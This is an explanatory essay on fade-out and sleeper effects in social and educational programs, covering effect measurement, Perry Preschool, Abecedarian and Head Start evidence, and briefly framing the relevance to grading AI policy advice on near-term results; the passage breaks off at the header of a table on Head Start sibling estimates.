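# Fade-out and sleeper effects in social and educational programs, and what they imply for AI advice graded on near-term results

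## What fade-out and sleeper effects are, and how program effects are measured

Fade-out is the shrinking of a program's effect after the program ends. A sleeper effect is an effect on a later outcome that earlier measurements did not show. Researchers use both terms in studying preschools, tutoring, home visits, job training and similar programs, which spend money on people now in the hope of improving their lives later. Both effects matter to anyone who has to judge such a program before its long-run results exist. That now includes people who build AI systems that advise on social policy, because a grader (the person, rule or model that scores an AI system's output during training or testing) may have only early results.

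Two preschool studies show how far early and late results can differ. *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2020) shows that Building Blocks, a mathematics curriculum tested in a trial of 834 pupils, gave preschoolers a large lead in math by the end of the year, but almost all of that lead had gone by fourth grade. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Gray-Lobe and colleagues, which compared children who got a place in Boston's public preschools by random draw with children who did not. The two groups did not differ on elementary school tests, but the children who got a place went on to get more education.

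### Estimating an effect

A program effect, or impact, is the difference in an outcome between people who were offered a program and comparable people who were not. Finding comparable people is hard. They have to stand in for the counterfactual, which is how the same people who were offered the program would have turned out without it, because nobody can observe that directly.

The most trusted way to find stand-ins is random assignment. The people offered the program are chosen at random, and the rest form the control group. The two groups are then alike on average in family income, ambition and even traits that nobody measured, so the control group's later results show roughly what would have happened to the others without the offer. A single draw can still produce unequal groups, especially if it is small. Many trials assign whole schools, and then precision depends much more on the number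 of schools than on the number of pupils. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank looking for old education trials to follow up, found that 48 of the 49 on its list had randomly assigned schools, villages or other groups.

Events after the draw can also distort a trial's result. If a school gives other help to children who missed out on tutoring, the measured effect is only the gain over that help. Children in the program may also pass on what they learned to friends in the control group (a spillover), which would shrink the measured effect. John Protzko's 2015 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, offers a check on this for programs that raised children's IQ. Spillover should have raised the control children's scores in the following years, but those scores did not rise, and the scores of the children in the programs fell. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026),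 who have studied fade-out for ten years, conclude that spillovers are probably not a major cause of it.

Participants who drop out of a study can also distort its measured effects. In ten English education trials that Weidmann and Miratrix examined in *Missing Presumed Different*, an average of 19 percent of pupils were missing from the results. This is a particular problem when the losses differ between the program and control groups. If the control group's poorest children move away, those who stay look better than the whole group would have, so the gap narrows and the effect seems to fade when it hasn't. If the poorest children leave the program group instead, a fading effect can seem to last.

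In a lottery study, a school with more applicants than places draws lots, and researchers compare the winners with the losers. Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Impacts of KIPP Charter Middle Schools on Four-Year College Enrollment* covers 2,070 applicants to middle schools run by KIPP, a network of US charter schools, and their college enrollment 11 to 14 years after the draw. Such a lottery is as random as any trial, but it includes only people who applied, and only schools with more applicants than places. Some winners also turn the place down, so the effect of the offer understates the effect of attending. If 60 of every 100 winners attend and the offer raises the winners' average score by 3 points, the effect on those who attended is about 5 points, provided that no losers got in and the offer did nothing for the winners who didn't attend.

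When places in a program were not assigned by lottery, researchers sometimes compare siblings, one of whom took part while the other did not. Siblings share parents, a home and much of their genetic makeup, as *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Genetically Informed Research* explains, so the comparison removes many of the differences between families. It does not remove differences between the siblings themselves, and parents may have sent one child to preschool because that child was struggling, or because the family had more money that year. The method also uses only families whose children differ in exposure, which can amplify any bias from factors siblings do not share, according to *Associations Between General and Specific Psychopathology Factors and 10-Year Clinically Relevant Outcomes*, a study of Swedish twins and siblings. *Associations of parental age with health and social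 factors in adult offspring* discusses another problem, which is that errors in the records of who took part pull sibling estimates toward zero more strongly than estimates from comparisons of unrelated people. The method also assumes that siblings do not influence one another, which is doubtful if the older child teaches the younger one to read.

### Effects in standard deviations

Tests use different scales, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The calculation is

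effect = (program group's average − control group's average) ÷ control group's SD

Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, prefer to divide by the control group's SD because a program may itself change the spread of participants' scores. On a test with an SD of 15 points, a lead of 4.5 points is an effect of 0.30 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average child in the program then scores higher than about 62 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if the program had no effect. Researchers convert yes-or-no outcomes in a similar way. In an example from *Do Meta-Analyses Oversell the Longer-Term Effects of Programs?* by MDRC, a US organization that runs large trials of social programs, an effect of 0.29 SD on college graduation amounts to about 13 percentage points when a quarter of the control group graduates.

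An effect measured in standard deviations (SD) means different things at different ages. Hill, Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2007, from national data on standardized tests, that children gain more than a full SD a year in kindergarten and less than a third of one in middle school. An effect of 0.30 SD in kindergarten and one of 0.10 SD in middle school therefore equal about the same number of months of schooling, so a drop from the first to the second may not be fade-out at all. Bailey, Duncan and colleagues take this point seriously but doubt that it explains much. Effects often fall by half or more within a year of a program's end, far faster than growth rates change from one grade to the next. They also fade on measures unrelated to school tests, such as surveys of life satisfaction.

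### Fade-out and the persistence rate

In an example from Watts and colleagues, a program raises math scores by 0.30 SD at its end, and a year later the effect is 0.10 SD. The persistence rate is the share of the effect that remains, 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33 percent. Fade-out is the share that has gone, (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ 0.30, or 67 percent. Under these definitions, a program can show both fade-out and persistence. Some researchers use "fadeout" only when almost no effect remains across a range of outcomes, so people can disagree about whether the effect in this example faded out.

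A rate like this doesn't show the size of the effect. A program whose effect goes from 0.60 to 0.20 SD also has 33 percent persistence, but its remaining effect is twice as large. The rate is useless when the first effect is close to zero. A change from 0.02 to 0.10 SD gives a rate of 500 percent, most of which is probably noise.

Fade-out can happen without anyone forgetting anything. In the Building Blocks trial, both groups' math scores kept rising after preschool, but the control group's rose faster. Many early-childhood researchers therefore prefer to call the pattern "catch-up", and some see it as good news for the children who missed the program. Bailey, Watts and Hart object that the control group shows what would have happened anyway, so once it has caught up, the children in the program are where they would have been without it. If the program was for poor children or struggling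 readers, both groups are then still behind other children.

This arithmetic works only if both measurements capture the same construct, meaning the same underlying skill or behavior. Clarke and colleagues found in 2016 that a kindergarten math program improved children's number sense, their basic feel for quantities. A year later, they found no effect on a broad math test that the children had not taken before. The gain in number sense may have faded, or it may have lasted without carrying over to the rest of mathematics, which would be a failure of transfer rather than fade-out. A test with the same name can also measure different skills at different ages. Reading comprehension depends heavily on decoding, the skill of turning letters into words, in first grade but almost entirely on understanding language by tenth grade, so a permanent gain in decoding would look like a fading gain in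 comprehension.

Measured effects also depend on who designed the test. A 2016 review by Cheung and Slavin found that effects are about twice as large on tests designed by a program's own researchers as on independent tests. If a study starts with the researchers' own test and later uses an independent one, the switch will therefore account for part of the drop. Watts and colleagues address this in their main analysis by linking early and late effects only when both use the same measure of the same construct.

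### Five paths

The persistence rate is no longer useful once a study reaches adulthood, because earnings, arrests and college degrees have no counterpart among measures of a five-year-old. Researchers can instead describe the whole path of an effect over time. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Path | Test scores at end of program | Test scores some years later | Adult outcomes |
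|---|---|---|---|
| Full persistence | 0.30 SD | 0.30 SD | Benefit |
| Full fade-out | 0.30 SD | 0 | No effect |
| Fade-out followed by adult effects | 0.30 SD | 0 | Benefit |
| No early effect followed by adult effects | 0 | 0 | Benefit |
| Reversal | 0.30 SD | −0.10 SD | Possible harm |

Most real programs fall somewhere between these rows, with part of the gain surviving. Perry Preschool, whose effect on IQ faded, is the usual example of fade-out followed by adult effects. Boston's preschools are the example of adult effects without an early test gain. In a reversal, the effect changes sign, in either direction. For example, one evaluation of a state pre-kindergarten program in Tennessee found that participants led on achievement tests at the end of the program but had fallen behind by second grade.

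"Sleeper effect" in its broad sense covers both adult benefits after a faded gain and adult benefits after no early gain at all, which need different explanations. If scores rose and then fell back, the early rise may have led to something else before it faded, perhaps a place in a better class. If scores never rose, either the early tests missed what the program changed or the adult result is a fluke. The paths are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because researchers drop some outcomes and add others as a study goes on, and report some results only for boys or only for girls. Hart and colleagues point out that the same study can fit several paths, depending on which outcomes a reader follows.

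The term "sleeper effect" comes from research on persuasion. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield reported in 1949 that a US Army film had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Psychologists came to use the term for a message that becomes more persuasive once people stop connecting it with its untrustworthy source. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, failed to produce the effect in seven experiments, but Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, found it under particular conditions, such as when people learn the source only after the message. Researchers on child development borrowed the term for effects of early experiences that appear much later.

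### Why few evaluations reach adulthood

Most evaluations stop when the program does, or soon after. Of 90 studies of programs to train children's executive function (skills such as self-control and holding things in mind), only 15 included any follow-up, on average 22 weeks after the program ended. Adult follow-ups are much rarer. Hart and colleagues screened 7,201 reports and kept 25 US studies that had measured a childhood program's effects both at its end and in adulthood.

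The long wait for results explains much of this. A child who starts preschool at four turns 25 twenty-one years later, long after the grant that paid for the trial has ended. By then the participants are hard to find. The Center for Global Development had to recover the original personal data and get approval to contact people again, and it still gave up on two trials that it tried to trace in 2024. Administrative records make follow-up cheaper. Straight Talk on Evidence describes a trial of Bottom Line, a program that helps low-income students get through college, that follows 2,422 students for seven years at a planned cost of under $200,000. The trial uses records that cover enrollment and degrees for nearly all US undergraduates. Such records contain little about skills or habits, but researchers can use them without having to find the participants.

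Because long follow-up is so scarce, evaluators judge programs by near-term indicators, which are outcomes available soon after a program, such as test scores or user ratings. The evaluation horizon, the period in which results can still affect the verdict, is often a year or less. Some economists try to extend it with a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-run outcome built from several short-run ones. Watts, Bailey and Li (2019), in *Aiming Further*, argue that the shortage of long trials also pushes researchers to put too much weight on short-run effects.

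Studies with larger early effects are more likely to run long, so long-running studies are not a random sample of all studies. MDRC could check this in one of its data sets because it had run all 30 trials, including those that stopped early. The trials covered 39 programs for college students, and researchers had full graduation data for only 12. Those 12 had raised second-semester enrollment by an average of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for the others. In a separate group of nine studies of college advising, the five that measured graduation had an average early effect of 0.44 SD, compared with 0.14 SD for the other four. The likely reasons are that a team with a weak early result may redesign the program, funders would rather pay to follow a likely success, and authors or editors may leave a disappointing study unpublished.

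This selection makes the long-run effects of a class of programs look larger than they are. It can also make effects appear to fade when they have not. If a program is followed up because of a large early gain, its first measurement was, on average, inflated by luck. When that luck does not repeat, the measured effect shrinks even if the true effect held steady.

Selecting trials by their early results can hide sleeper effects altogether. The Center for Global Development wants to know whether better reading skills in primary school lead to better adult lives, so it needs trials that improved reading. It requires an early effect of at least 0.1 SD that is statistically significant at the 10 percent level, which rules out 14 of its 49 eligible trials. It also would not take forward a trial whose gains had faded to negligible levels within a year. These criteria are sensible for its question,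 but a program with the pattern of Boston's preschools would fail the early-effect requirement.

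## Perry Preschool: IQ gains that faded and adult differences that remained

Perry Preschool would have passed a screen based on early effects. At age five, its pupils led the control group by 0.75 SD in IQ, about 11 points on a test with an SD of 15, according to Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2017) in *Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions*. By age eight the lead was 0.08 SD, too small to distinguish from chance. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the program's effect had worn off. Researchers have since followed the participants to age 54. As adults, those who had attended the preschool earned more, had fewer arrests and were more likely to have finished high school. Advocates of public preschool rely heavily on these results, but economists and psychologists still disagree about how far to trust them.

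### The program and the draw

David Weikart and his colleagues started the program in Ypsilanti, Michigan, in 1962 and ran it until 1967. They recruited 123 Black children from poor families around Perry Elementary School, in five yearly intakes, and chose children with low IQ scores, which averaged about 79 at the start.

The children came to class for two and a half hours every weekday morning, 30 weeks a year. A teacher also visited each child and mother at home for an hour and a half each week. Four teachers looked after 20 to 25 children. Most children stayed for two years, though the first intake got only one. The children planned an activity, carried it out and then went over it with a teacher, a routine that grew into the HighScope curriculum, which many preschools still use. The program cost $21,151 per child in 2017 dollars. The control group got no program, and their families had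 no similar preschool nearby (García, Heckman and Ronda, 2021, *The Lasting Effects of Early Childhood Education on Promoting the Skills*). The study therefore compared preschool with no preschool, a wider contrast than most trials could arrange today.

People often describe Perry as a simple random draw, but the procedure was more complicated. García and colleagues reconstruct it as follows:

1. Younger siblings joined the same group as an older brother or sister already in the study.
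2. Staff ranked the other children by IQ, then put the odd ranks in one group and the even ranks in another.
3. They swapped some children to even out the numbers of boys and girls and the families' social and economic status, while keeping average IQ about equal.
4. A coin toss decided which group got the program.
5. Staff then moved some children of working mothers out of the program group and took in control children whose mothers did not work, because working mothers had trouble fitting in the home visits.

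The only random step in assigning children was one coin toss for each intake. Staff choices shaped the groups before the toss and, more seriously, after it. The final groups had 58 program children and 65 controls. At the start, 9 percent of program mothers worked, compared with 31 percent of control mothers. A mother's job might mean more money at home or less time with the child, so it is unclear which way the imbalance biases the results. HighScope, the foundation Weikart's team set up to continue the work, found that the imbalance made little difference, since the mother's employment had a correlation of at most 0.13 with any main outcome.

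García and colleagues say they do not know the exact form of the failure. To adjust for it, they give more weight to participants whose background made them less likely to be in their group or at the follow-up, and they predict what each participant's result would have been in the other group. Their estimate is sound if either the weights or the predictions are right. It still depends on the background facts staff recorded in the 1960s, and if staff had other reasons for moving a child, no adjustment can account for them.

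### What faded and what did not

The persistence rate for IQ from age five to age eight is 0.08 ÷ 0.75, or about 11 percent. That is severe fade-out, but the trial is too small to show that it was complete. For two groups of 58 and 65 children, the standard error of a difference, which is the typical size of a chance error, is roughly

√(1/58 + 1/65) ≈ 0.18 SD

A 95 percent range around 0.08 SD therefore runs from about −0.27 to 0.43. The program's effect on IQ at age eight may have been zero, or still half its original size.

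The program group's advantage in school achievement lasted longer than its advantage in IQ. HighScope reported that the group did better on achievement tests at ages 7, 8, 9 and 14 and on literacy tests at 19 and 27. *Reducing Racial Inequities in Health*, a review of programs that might narrow health gaps, reports that at age 10 the two groups had similar IQs but the program children had higher achievement scores, which it attributes to greater motivation to learn. Bailey, Watts and Hart conclude that "complete fadeout" followed by large adult effects is an oversimplification of Perry. In their reading, the IQ gain faded, the achievement gain shrank but lasted, and the adult results are less puzzling than they seem from IQ alone.

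I'd be wary of generalizing from Perry's lasting achievement gain, though. Of the five researcher-run preschool studies with achievement scores counted in a 1993 Education Week commentary, only Perry found a lasting increase. The commentator blamed lost participants and weak designs for the apparent fade-out in the others, but Perry may equally have been the exception.

### Graduation, earnings and arrests

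HighScope's researchers produced the table's figures for ages 27 and 40. The last four rows come from *Perry Preschool at 50* (Baulos, García and Heckman, 2024), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Its data cover 102 of the original 123 participants.

| Outcome | Control group | Program group | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or equivalent, by 40 | 60% | 77% | +17 points | under 0.05 |
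| Median yearly earnings at 27 | $10,000 | $12,000 | +$2,000 | under 0.05 |
| Median yearly earnings at 40 | $15,300 | $20,800 | +$5,500 | under 0.05 |
| Five or more adult arrests by 27 | 29% | 7% | −22 points | under 0.05 |
| Five or more arrests by 40 | 55% | 36% | −19 points | under 0.05 |
| High school graduate, midlife data | 52% | 72% | +20 points | 0.021 |
| Average yearly earnings, ages 20 to 40, in 2021 dollars | $16,299 | $24,126 | +$7,827 | 0.018 |
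| Never arrested, up to 54 | 46% | 64% | +18 points | 0.039 |
| Days in jail or prison, up to 54 | 1,327 | 946 | −381 | 0.237 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the program had no effect. All of these are one-sided, so they test only whether the program helped. HighScope's researchers defend this by saying that their hypotheses clearly pointed in one direction by this stage of the study. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would roughly double each value, and the 0.039 for arrests would then be above the usual 0.05 threshold. The tests also cover the whole range of an outcome, such as the total number of arrests, rather than the exact percentages in the table.

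One-sided tests for benefits also cannot flag results that favor the control group. Among participants who had become parents, García and colleagues report that 20 percent of the control group had graduated from college, against 5 percent of the program group. That is about eight people against two, so it may mean little. With so few people, a change of definition can reverse the result. The 2024 paper defines college graduation by completed years of education and gives 5 percent for the control group and 7 percent for the program group.

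The arrest figures are also inconsistent. In the 2024 table, 46 percent of the control group had never been arrested by age 54, but the paper's text gives 46 percent as the share who had. In HighScope's official records, 71 percent of the control group had been arrested by age 40. The two teams must have counted different arrests or different people. The program group did better in both counts, but the size of the difference depends on the count.

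### The dispute over crime

Much of the program's estimated benefit depends on whether the crime result is real. In a cost-benefit analysis, HighScope estimated a return to society of about $16 per dollar spent. Reduced crime, almost all of it among men, accounted for 88 percent of the part that went to the general public.

Anderson (2008), in *Multiple Inference and Gender Differences in the Effects of Early Intervention*, reanalyzed Perry, Abecedarian, and the Early Training Project out of concern about the number of tests. If a program does nothing and researchers run 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Perry's researchers had dozens of outcomes to choose from and could split each one by sex and by age. Anderson recommends declaring in advance which tests belong together, then either combining the measures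 into one or reporting p-values adjusted for the number of tests alongside the ordinary ones.

In an analysis of Perry summarized by Hart and colleagues, support for an effect on boys' crime was weak, and other early childhood evaluations gave little sign of one. The effect on an index of many adult outcomes was smaller than the striking results on male crime. Hart and colleagues also note that analyses of Perry have used samples of anywhere from 60 to 120 people and have differed in how they treat the sexes.

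HighScope's researchers answer that almost every comparison of arrests, crimes and sentences favored the program group. This is some evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds because the outcomes overlap, and a man who stays out of prison in his thirties improves several of them at once. The difference also varied with age. The program group had significantly fewer adult arrests by age 27, but not significantly fewer arrests as juveniles or between 28 and 40.

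James Heckman, a University of Chicago economist, and his colleagues have defended Perry for more than a decade. Their main tool for small samples is the permutation test, in which researchers shuffle the labels "program" and "control" among the participants many times and count how often a shuffle produces a gap as large as the real one. Unlike ordinary tests, it doesn't rely on approximations that can fail when there are few participants. The group's 2010 reanalysis also corrected for the swaps and for multiple tests, and confirmed many of the earlier findings. Baulos and colleagues accuse critics of ignoring this work when they call the sample too small.

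A small sample doesn't make a significant result invalid, but it does make the estimated size unreliable. In a trial like Perry, a difference needs to reach about 0.35 SD to pass a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. If the true effect is 0.15 SD, any significant estimate will be more than twice the true effect. Permutation tests don't fix that, and they don't settle which outcomes deserve attention. The evidence for some lasting adult benefit looks fairly good to me, but the benefit-cost ratios rest on the least secure part of that evidence.

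Some of Perry's evaluators had ties to the program. Blueprints, a US registry that rates programs for young people, reviewed three Perry studies and found that one met its standards. The program's developer conducted that study. Schweinhart, who summarized the age-40 results in *The High/Scope Perry Preschool Study Through Age 40*, was president of the HighScope foundation. Heckman's team is independent of the foundation, but it uses data on the same 123 children.

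### Did the cognitive gain survive to 54?

Tests at age 54 provide the most direct challenge to the claim that the IQ gains faded. García and colleagues used items from the Raven test, in which people complete visual patterns, and the Stroop test, in which they name the color of a word's ink while ignoring the word. In the version that Baulos and colleagues report, the program group scored 0.48 SD higher on cognitive skills (p = 0.005) and 0.50 SD higher on non-cognitive skills such as persistence (p = 0.011). They conclude that effects on IQ do not fade "when measured correctly."

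That claim goes further than the data. The participants did not take these tests as children, so there is no earlier effect to compare with the one at 54. The drop from 0.75 to 0.08 SD was on a childhood IQ test, and a good result on other tests decades later does not reverse it. The program might have improved a mental ability that the childhood test measured poorly. The participants' extra schooling and steadier work might also have improved their thinking later, which would make the gain a result of their better lives rather than the cause.

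Missing interviews also complicate the comparison. Researchers interviewed 52 of the 58 program participants but only 50 of the 65 controls. Six program participants and nine controls had died, and researchers missed another six controls for other reasons. If the missing controls were worse off than those interviewed, the true gap is larger than the measured one. García and colleagues adjust for this with the weights described above.

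Researchers also disagree about what connects the preschool years with the adult results. In HighScope's model, the temporary IQ gain made children more motivated in school and kept some out of classes for the mentally impaired. Among girls, 36 percent of the control group were placed in such classes, against 8 percent of the program group. Heckman and his colleagues give more weight to better behavior, especially among boys, and more recently to parents. Using records from when the children were three to five, Baulos and colleagues found that program mothers scored 0.3 SD higher on a measure of parenting (p = 0.027). Bailey, Watts and Hart are not convinced that anyone has found the link, because the skills measured in childhood account for much less than the full adult effect.

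### The participants' children

At age 54, the participants also each answered questions about up to five of their children. García and colleagues had data on 104 children of 41 control parents and 110 children of 40 program parents. The children's average age was 28. The researchers averaged the results within each family because only the parents had been randomly assigned.

Four of 13 outcomes favored the program families at the 10 percent significance level. The employment rate for children in program families was 26 points higher than the control group's 42 percent (p = 0.008), and the share who had never been suspended from school was 17 points higher than the control group's 54 percent (p = 0.024). Good health was 11 points more common (p = 0.038), and the share who had never divorced was 8 points higher (p = 0.066). There was no clear gain in high school graduation or college, and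 the estimate for teenage pregnancy favored the control group.

If the program had no effect, about one of the 13 outcomes would be significant at the 10 percent level by chance. García and colleagues calculate that getting four by chance is very unlikely. Their count of positive estimates, 10 of 13, is weaker evidence (p = 0.128). The employment estimate also depends on the statistical adjustments, falling from 26 points to 17 without them. And all of these outcomes come from parents' reports about their children. Still, if the effects are real, even a study that followed every participant to retirement would have missed some of the program's benefits.

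### Abecedarian, where the IQ gain lasted

The Carolina Abecedarian Project, which began in 1972, gave poor children far more than Perry did. It provided full-day, year-round care from about eight weeks of age until they started school. Of 111 children, 57 got the program and 54 did not. The program group's IQ lead shrank during the program but lasted well past age eight, and the group still scored higher at 21.

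Yet the adult results look broadly similar. Baulos and colleagues report that Abecedarian raised high school graduation by 20 percentage points from 53 percent (p = 0.025), the same gain as Perry's. It raised college graduation by 21 points from 9 percent (p = 0.007), which Perry did not match. The program group had also spent time in jail less often by age 30 (p = 0.027), although an earlier follow-up had found no difference in arrests at 19. *Gender Differences in the Benefits of an Influential Early Childhood Program* (Garcia, Heckman and Ziff, 2017) found that girls gained more than boys.

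Evidently, a program could help more children finish high school without a lasting IQ gain. A lasting gain may have helped with college, but two small trials of such different programs are not enough to show whether it did.

### Three curricula, one early result

Weikart's group then tested whether the curriculum mattered. From the late 1960s they randomly assigned 68 poor children in Ypsilanti to three preschools. One used the HighScope curriculum, another was a traditional nursery school built around play, and the third used direct instruction, which ASCD's *Why Curriculum Matters in Early Childhood Education* describes as a scripted approach in which the teacher presented activities and the children responded. Schweinhart, Weikart and Larner report in *Consequences of Three Preschool Curriculum Models through Age 15* that average IQ across the three preschools rose from 78 to 105 in the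 first year. Some of that rise was probably not due to preschool, since children chosen for low scores tend to score higher when retested. The study had no untreated group to measure how much of the rise this explained.

Up to age 10 the three groups did about equally well in school, with a slight edge for direct instruction, so there was no reason to avoid that curriculum based on those results. But at 15 the direct-instruction group reportedly had significantly more delinquency than the other two, including five times as many acts of property violence. According to Baulos and colleagues, similar problems appeared at 23. Education Week (1997) reported that the other two groups also did more volunteer work at that age. It added that the researchers did not know whether the HighScope curriculum would prevent crime among young people who were not poor.

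The finding rests on interviews with 54 of the 68 participants at age 15, or about 18 per curriculum, so a handful of boys in one group could produce a fivefold difference. The study also had no untreated group, so the researchers cannot tell whether direct instruction caused delinquency or the other two preschools prevented it. Carl Bereiter and Russell Gersten both published critiques in 1986, and Siegfried Engelmann, who developed the direct-instruction program, published another in 1999. Critics also point to studies by Evans in 1985 and Mills in 2002 that failed to reproduce the result. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since HighScope was testing its own curriculum against a rival's and Bereiter had helped design early direct-instruction preschools.

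## Head Start: faded test gains and a disputed adult effect

Perry and Abecedarian together enrolled 234 children, and researchers ran both programs. Head Start, the US government's preschool program for poor children, is the main test of whether their results hold at scale. It now serves more than 800,000 children and costs over $11 billion a year, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Early Learning Across Decades*. Local organizations run the centers with federal grants, and the centers differ widely. One national randomized trial has tested the program, but it followed children only to third grade. The evidence on adult outcomes comes from studies without random assignment, and their results conflict.

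Head Start began in the summer of 1965 as an eight-week program for more than 500,000 children, part of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. It soon became a school-year program for fewer children. Centers held classes, arranged medical and dental checkups, and hired some of the parents. The government's original grant application did not mention academic skills, so test scores measure only part of what the program was meant to do. The early participants were very poor. About one family in ten had no running water, and fewer than a third of the mothers had finished high school.

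### The national trial

In 1998 Congress ordered a study of Head Start's effects. *Head Start Impact Study Final Report* (Puma, Bell and colleagues, 2010) describes the resulting trial, which randomly assigned 4,667 applicants at 383 centers in 23 states in fall 2002. On average, a center offered places to 16 of these children and turned away 11, who formed the control group. The researchers analyzed the 2,559 three-year-olds and the 2,108 four-year-olds separately. They had also picked the centers at random, so the results describe nearly the whole program, including its weak centers. They left out programs for tribes and migrant farm workers, and the 15 percent of programs with too few surplus applicants to form a control group.

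The table gives the effects of being offered a place, in standard deviations (SD). "None" means the effect was not statistically significant at the 10 percent level.

| Test | Four-year-olds, end of Head Start year | Four-year-olds, end of first grade | Three-year-olds, end of Head Start year | Three-year-olds, end of first grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying letters and words | 0.22 | None | 0.26 | None |
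| Vocabulary | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | None |
| Spelling | 0.15 | None | None | None |
| Math problems | None | None | 0.15 | None |
| Oral comprehension | None | None | None | 0.08 |

These early gains were real but modest. Among four-year-olds, the vocabulary effect moved the average child from the 27th percentile of all US children to the 31st. By the end of kindergarten, the four-year-old group had no significant effect on any cognitive measure. Each group had one significant effect at the end of first grade, but this is weak evidence of a lasting gain. The researchers tested about 20 cognitive measures per group, so chance alone would produce about two significant results at the 10 percent level.

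About a fifth of the four-year-olds are missing from any one round of data, and with the rest, the standard error is roughly 0.05 SD. The trial could rule out a large remaining effect but would usually miss one of 0.05 SD, so failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there was none.

The Administration for Children and Families' *Third Grade Follow-up to the Head Start Impact Study* (2012) reports one remaining cognitive effect in each age group at the end of third grade. For the four-year-olds it was on a reading test, according to Education Week. Parents of the four-year-old group reported better behavior in first and third grade, while teachers reported the opposite. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, reported that Head Start children were more likely to have repeated a grade. Parents in the three-year-old group reported some lasting improvements in how they raised their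 children.

### What the control children did instead

Unlike Perry's control families, many of the families that Head Start turned away in 2002 found another preschool, and some got into Head Start anyway, usually at a center outside the study. Puma and colleagues recorded where the children were in spring 2003.

| Main care setting | Four-year-olds, offered a place | Four-year-olds, control | Three-year-olds, offered a place | Three-year-olds, control |
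|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head Start | 76.7% | 13.8% | 84.2% | 17.8% |
| Another preschool or child care center | 11.1% | 35.3% | 6.7% | 25.2% |
| Parents only | 9.1% | 39.7% | 6.7% | 38.4% |
| Other care | 3.1% | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.6% |

Among four-year-olds, the offer raised Head Start attendance by 62.9 percentage points and cut attendance at other centers by 24.2 points. So about 38 percent of the children it brought into Head Start (24.2 ÷ 62.9) would otherwise have gone to another center. For three-year-olds, the share is about 28 percent. Kline and Walters (2016), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, put the overall share at roughly a third.

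The trial's result is therefore an average of two different effects:

effect of attending = (share from home × effect compared with home) + (share from other centers × effect compared with other centers)

Here "home" includes care by relatives and other informal care. For three-year-olds, the offer raised letter and word identification by 0.26 SD. Dividing by the 66.4-percentage-point rise in attendance gives 0.39 SD for the children who attended because of the offer. If Head Start were no better than the other centers, the whole gain would come from the 72 percent of these children who would otherwise have been at home, and the effect on them would be 0.39 ÷ 0.72, or 0.54 SD, about twice the published figure. The assumption is plausible. Gibbs reports that reanalyses of the trial found little or no gain at centers that drew children from other preschools. Kline and Walters also found larger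 effects for children who would not otherwise have attended preschool, and for children who were less likely to enroll in Head Start.

The trial thus measured what a Head Start place adds in a town that already has other preschools. That is what a government needs to know when deciding whether to fund more places, but it isn't what Perry measured. The other preschools also lower the net cost of Head Start, because the government saves money when a child leaves another publicly funded preschool. With those savings included, Kline and Walters estimate a benefit-cost ratio well above one. However, they calculate the benefits by converting early test gains into dollars, which relies on a link between test scores and adult earnings that nobody has observed for these children.

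Control children's attendance at other preschools can explain why the first effects were small, but it explains less of the later fade-out, since the four-year-olds' gains appeared despite it and then disappeared in kindergarten. The three-year-olds' control group, however, could enter Head Start at age four, and half did, compared with 63 percent of the group offered a place a year earlier. By then about 90 percent of both groups were in some kind of center. Much of the three-year-olds' apparent fade-out is what one would expect when the control group gets nearly the same program a year late.

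Head Start's effects on test scores also vary widely between centers. Gibbs cites estimates that put the SD across centers at nearly 0.20, about as large as the average effect. Gains were larger for children who started with low skills, and they lasted for Spanish speakers.

### Comparing siblings

Because nobody has followed the trial's children past third grade, researchers have looked elsewhere for adult effects. The economist David Deming published an influential study in 2009, using a US survey of women who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979 and of their children. Head Start families were poorer than others, so a simple comparison of participants with other children would make the program look worse than it was. Deming compared siblings instead. Pages, Lukes and colleagues (2019), in *Elusive Longer-Run Impacts of Head Start*, reproduce his method, which works as follows:

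1. Keep only families in which at least two children had different preschool experiences: Head Start, another preschool or none.
2. Subtract the family's average outcome from each child's outcome, to remove what the siblings share.
3. Adjust for recorded differences between the siblings from before preschool, such as birth order and who looked after them as babies.
4. Estimate the average gap between the children who went to Head Start and their siblings who had no preschool.

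In one line, the model is

outcome = family effect + β₁ × Head Start + β₂ × other preschool + δ × background + error

where β₁ is the effect of Head Start compared with no preschool. If a girl went to Head Start and finished high school, and her brother stayed home and dropped out, their family pushes β₁ up.

Deming's sample had 1,251 children, nearly all born between 1976 and 1986. Head Start raised their test scores by 0.15 SD at ages five and six and by 0.06 SD at ages 11 to 14, so 40 percent of the early gain remained. For young adulthood, he averaged six outcomes into one index: high school graduation, college attendance, teenage parenthood, being out of both work and school, trouble with the law, and poor health. Using one index avoids the multiple-testing problem that Anderson raised about Perry. Head Start children scored 0.23 SD higher on the index than their siblings without preschool,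 and their high school graduation rate was 8.5 percentage points higher.

This looks like Perry's pattern in a program that served hundreds of thousands. But the standard error of the first test gain was 0.09 SD, so even that gain is hard to tell from zero. The adults were also young, with a median age of 23, so Deming had to project their later wages. He expected a gain of about 11 percent.

### Ten more years, and younger siblings

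Pages and colleagues used data from the same survey up to 2014. They first followed the children in Deming's study for another decade, then applied his method to 2,144 children from the survey, most of whom had been too young for his study. More than three-quarters of this younger cohort turned four after 1990. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Effect of Head Start compared with no preschool (SD) | Deming's cohort | Younger cohort |
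|---|---|---|
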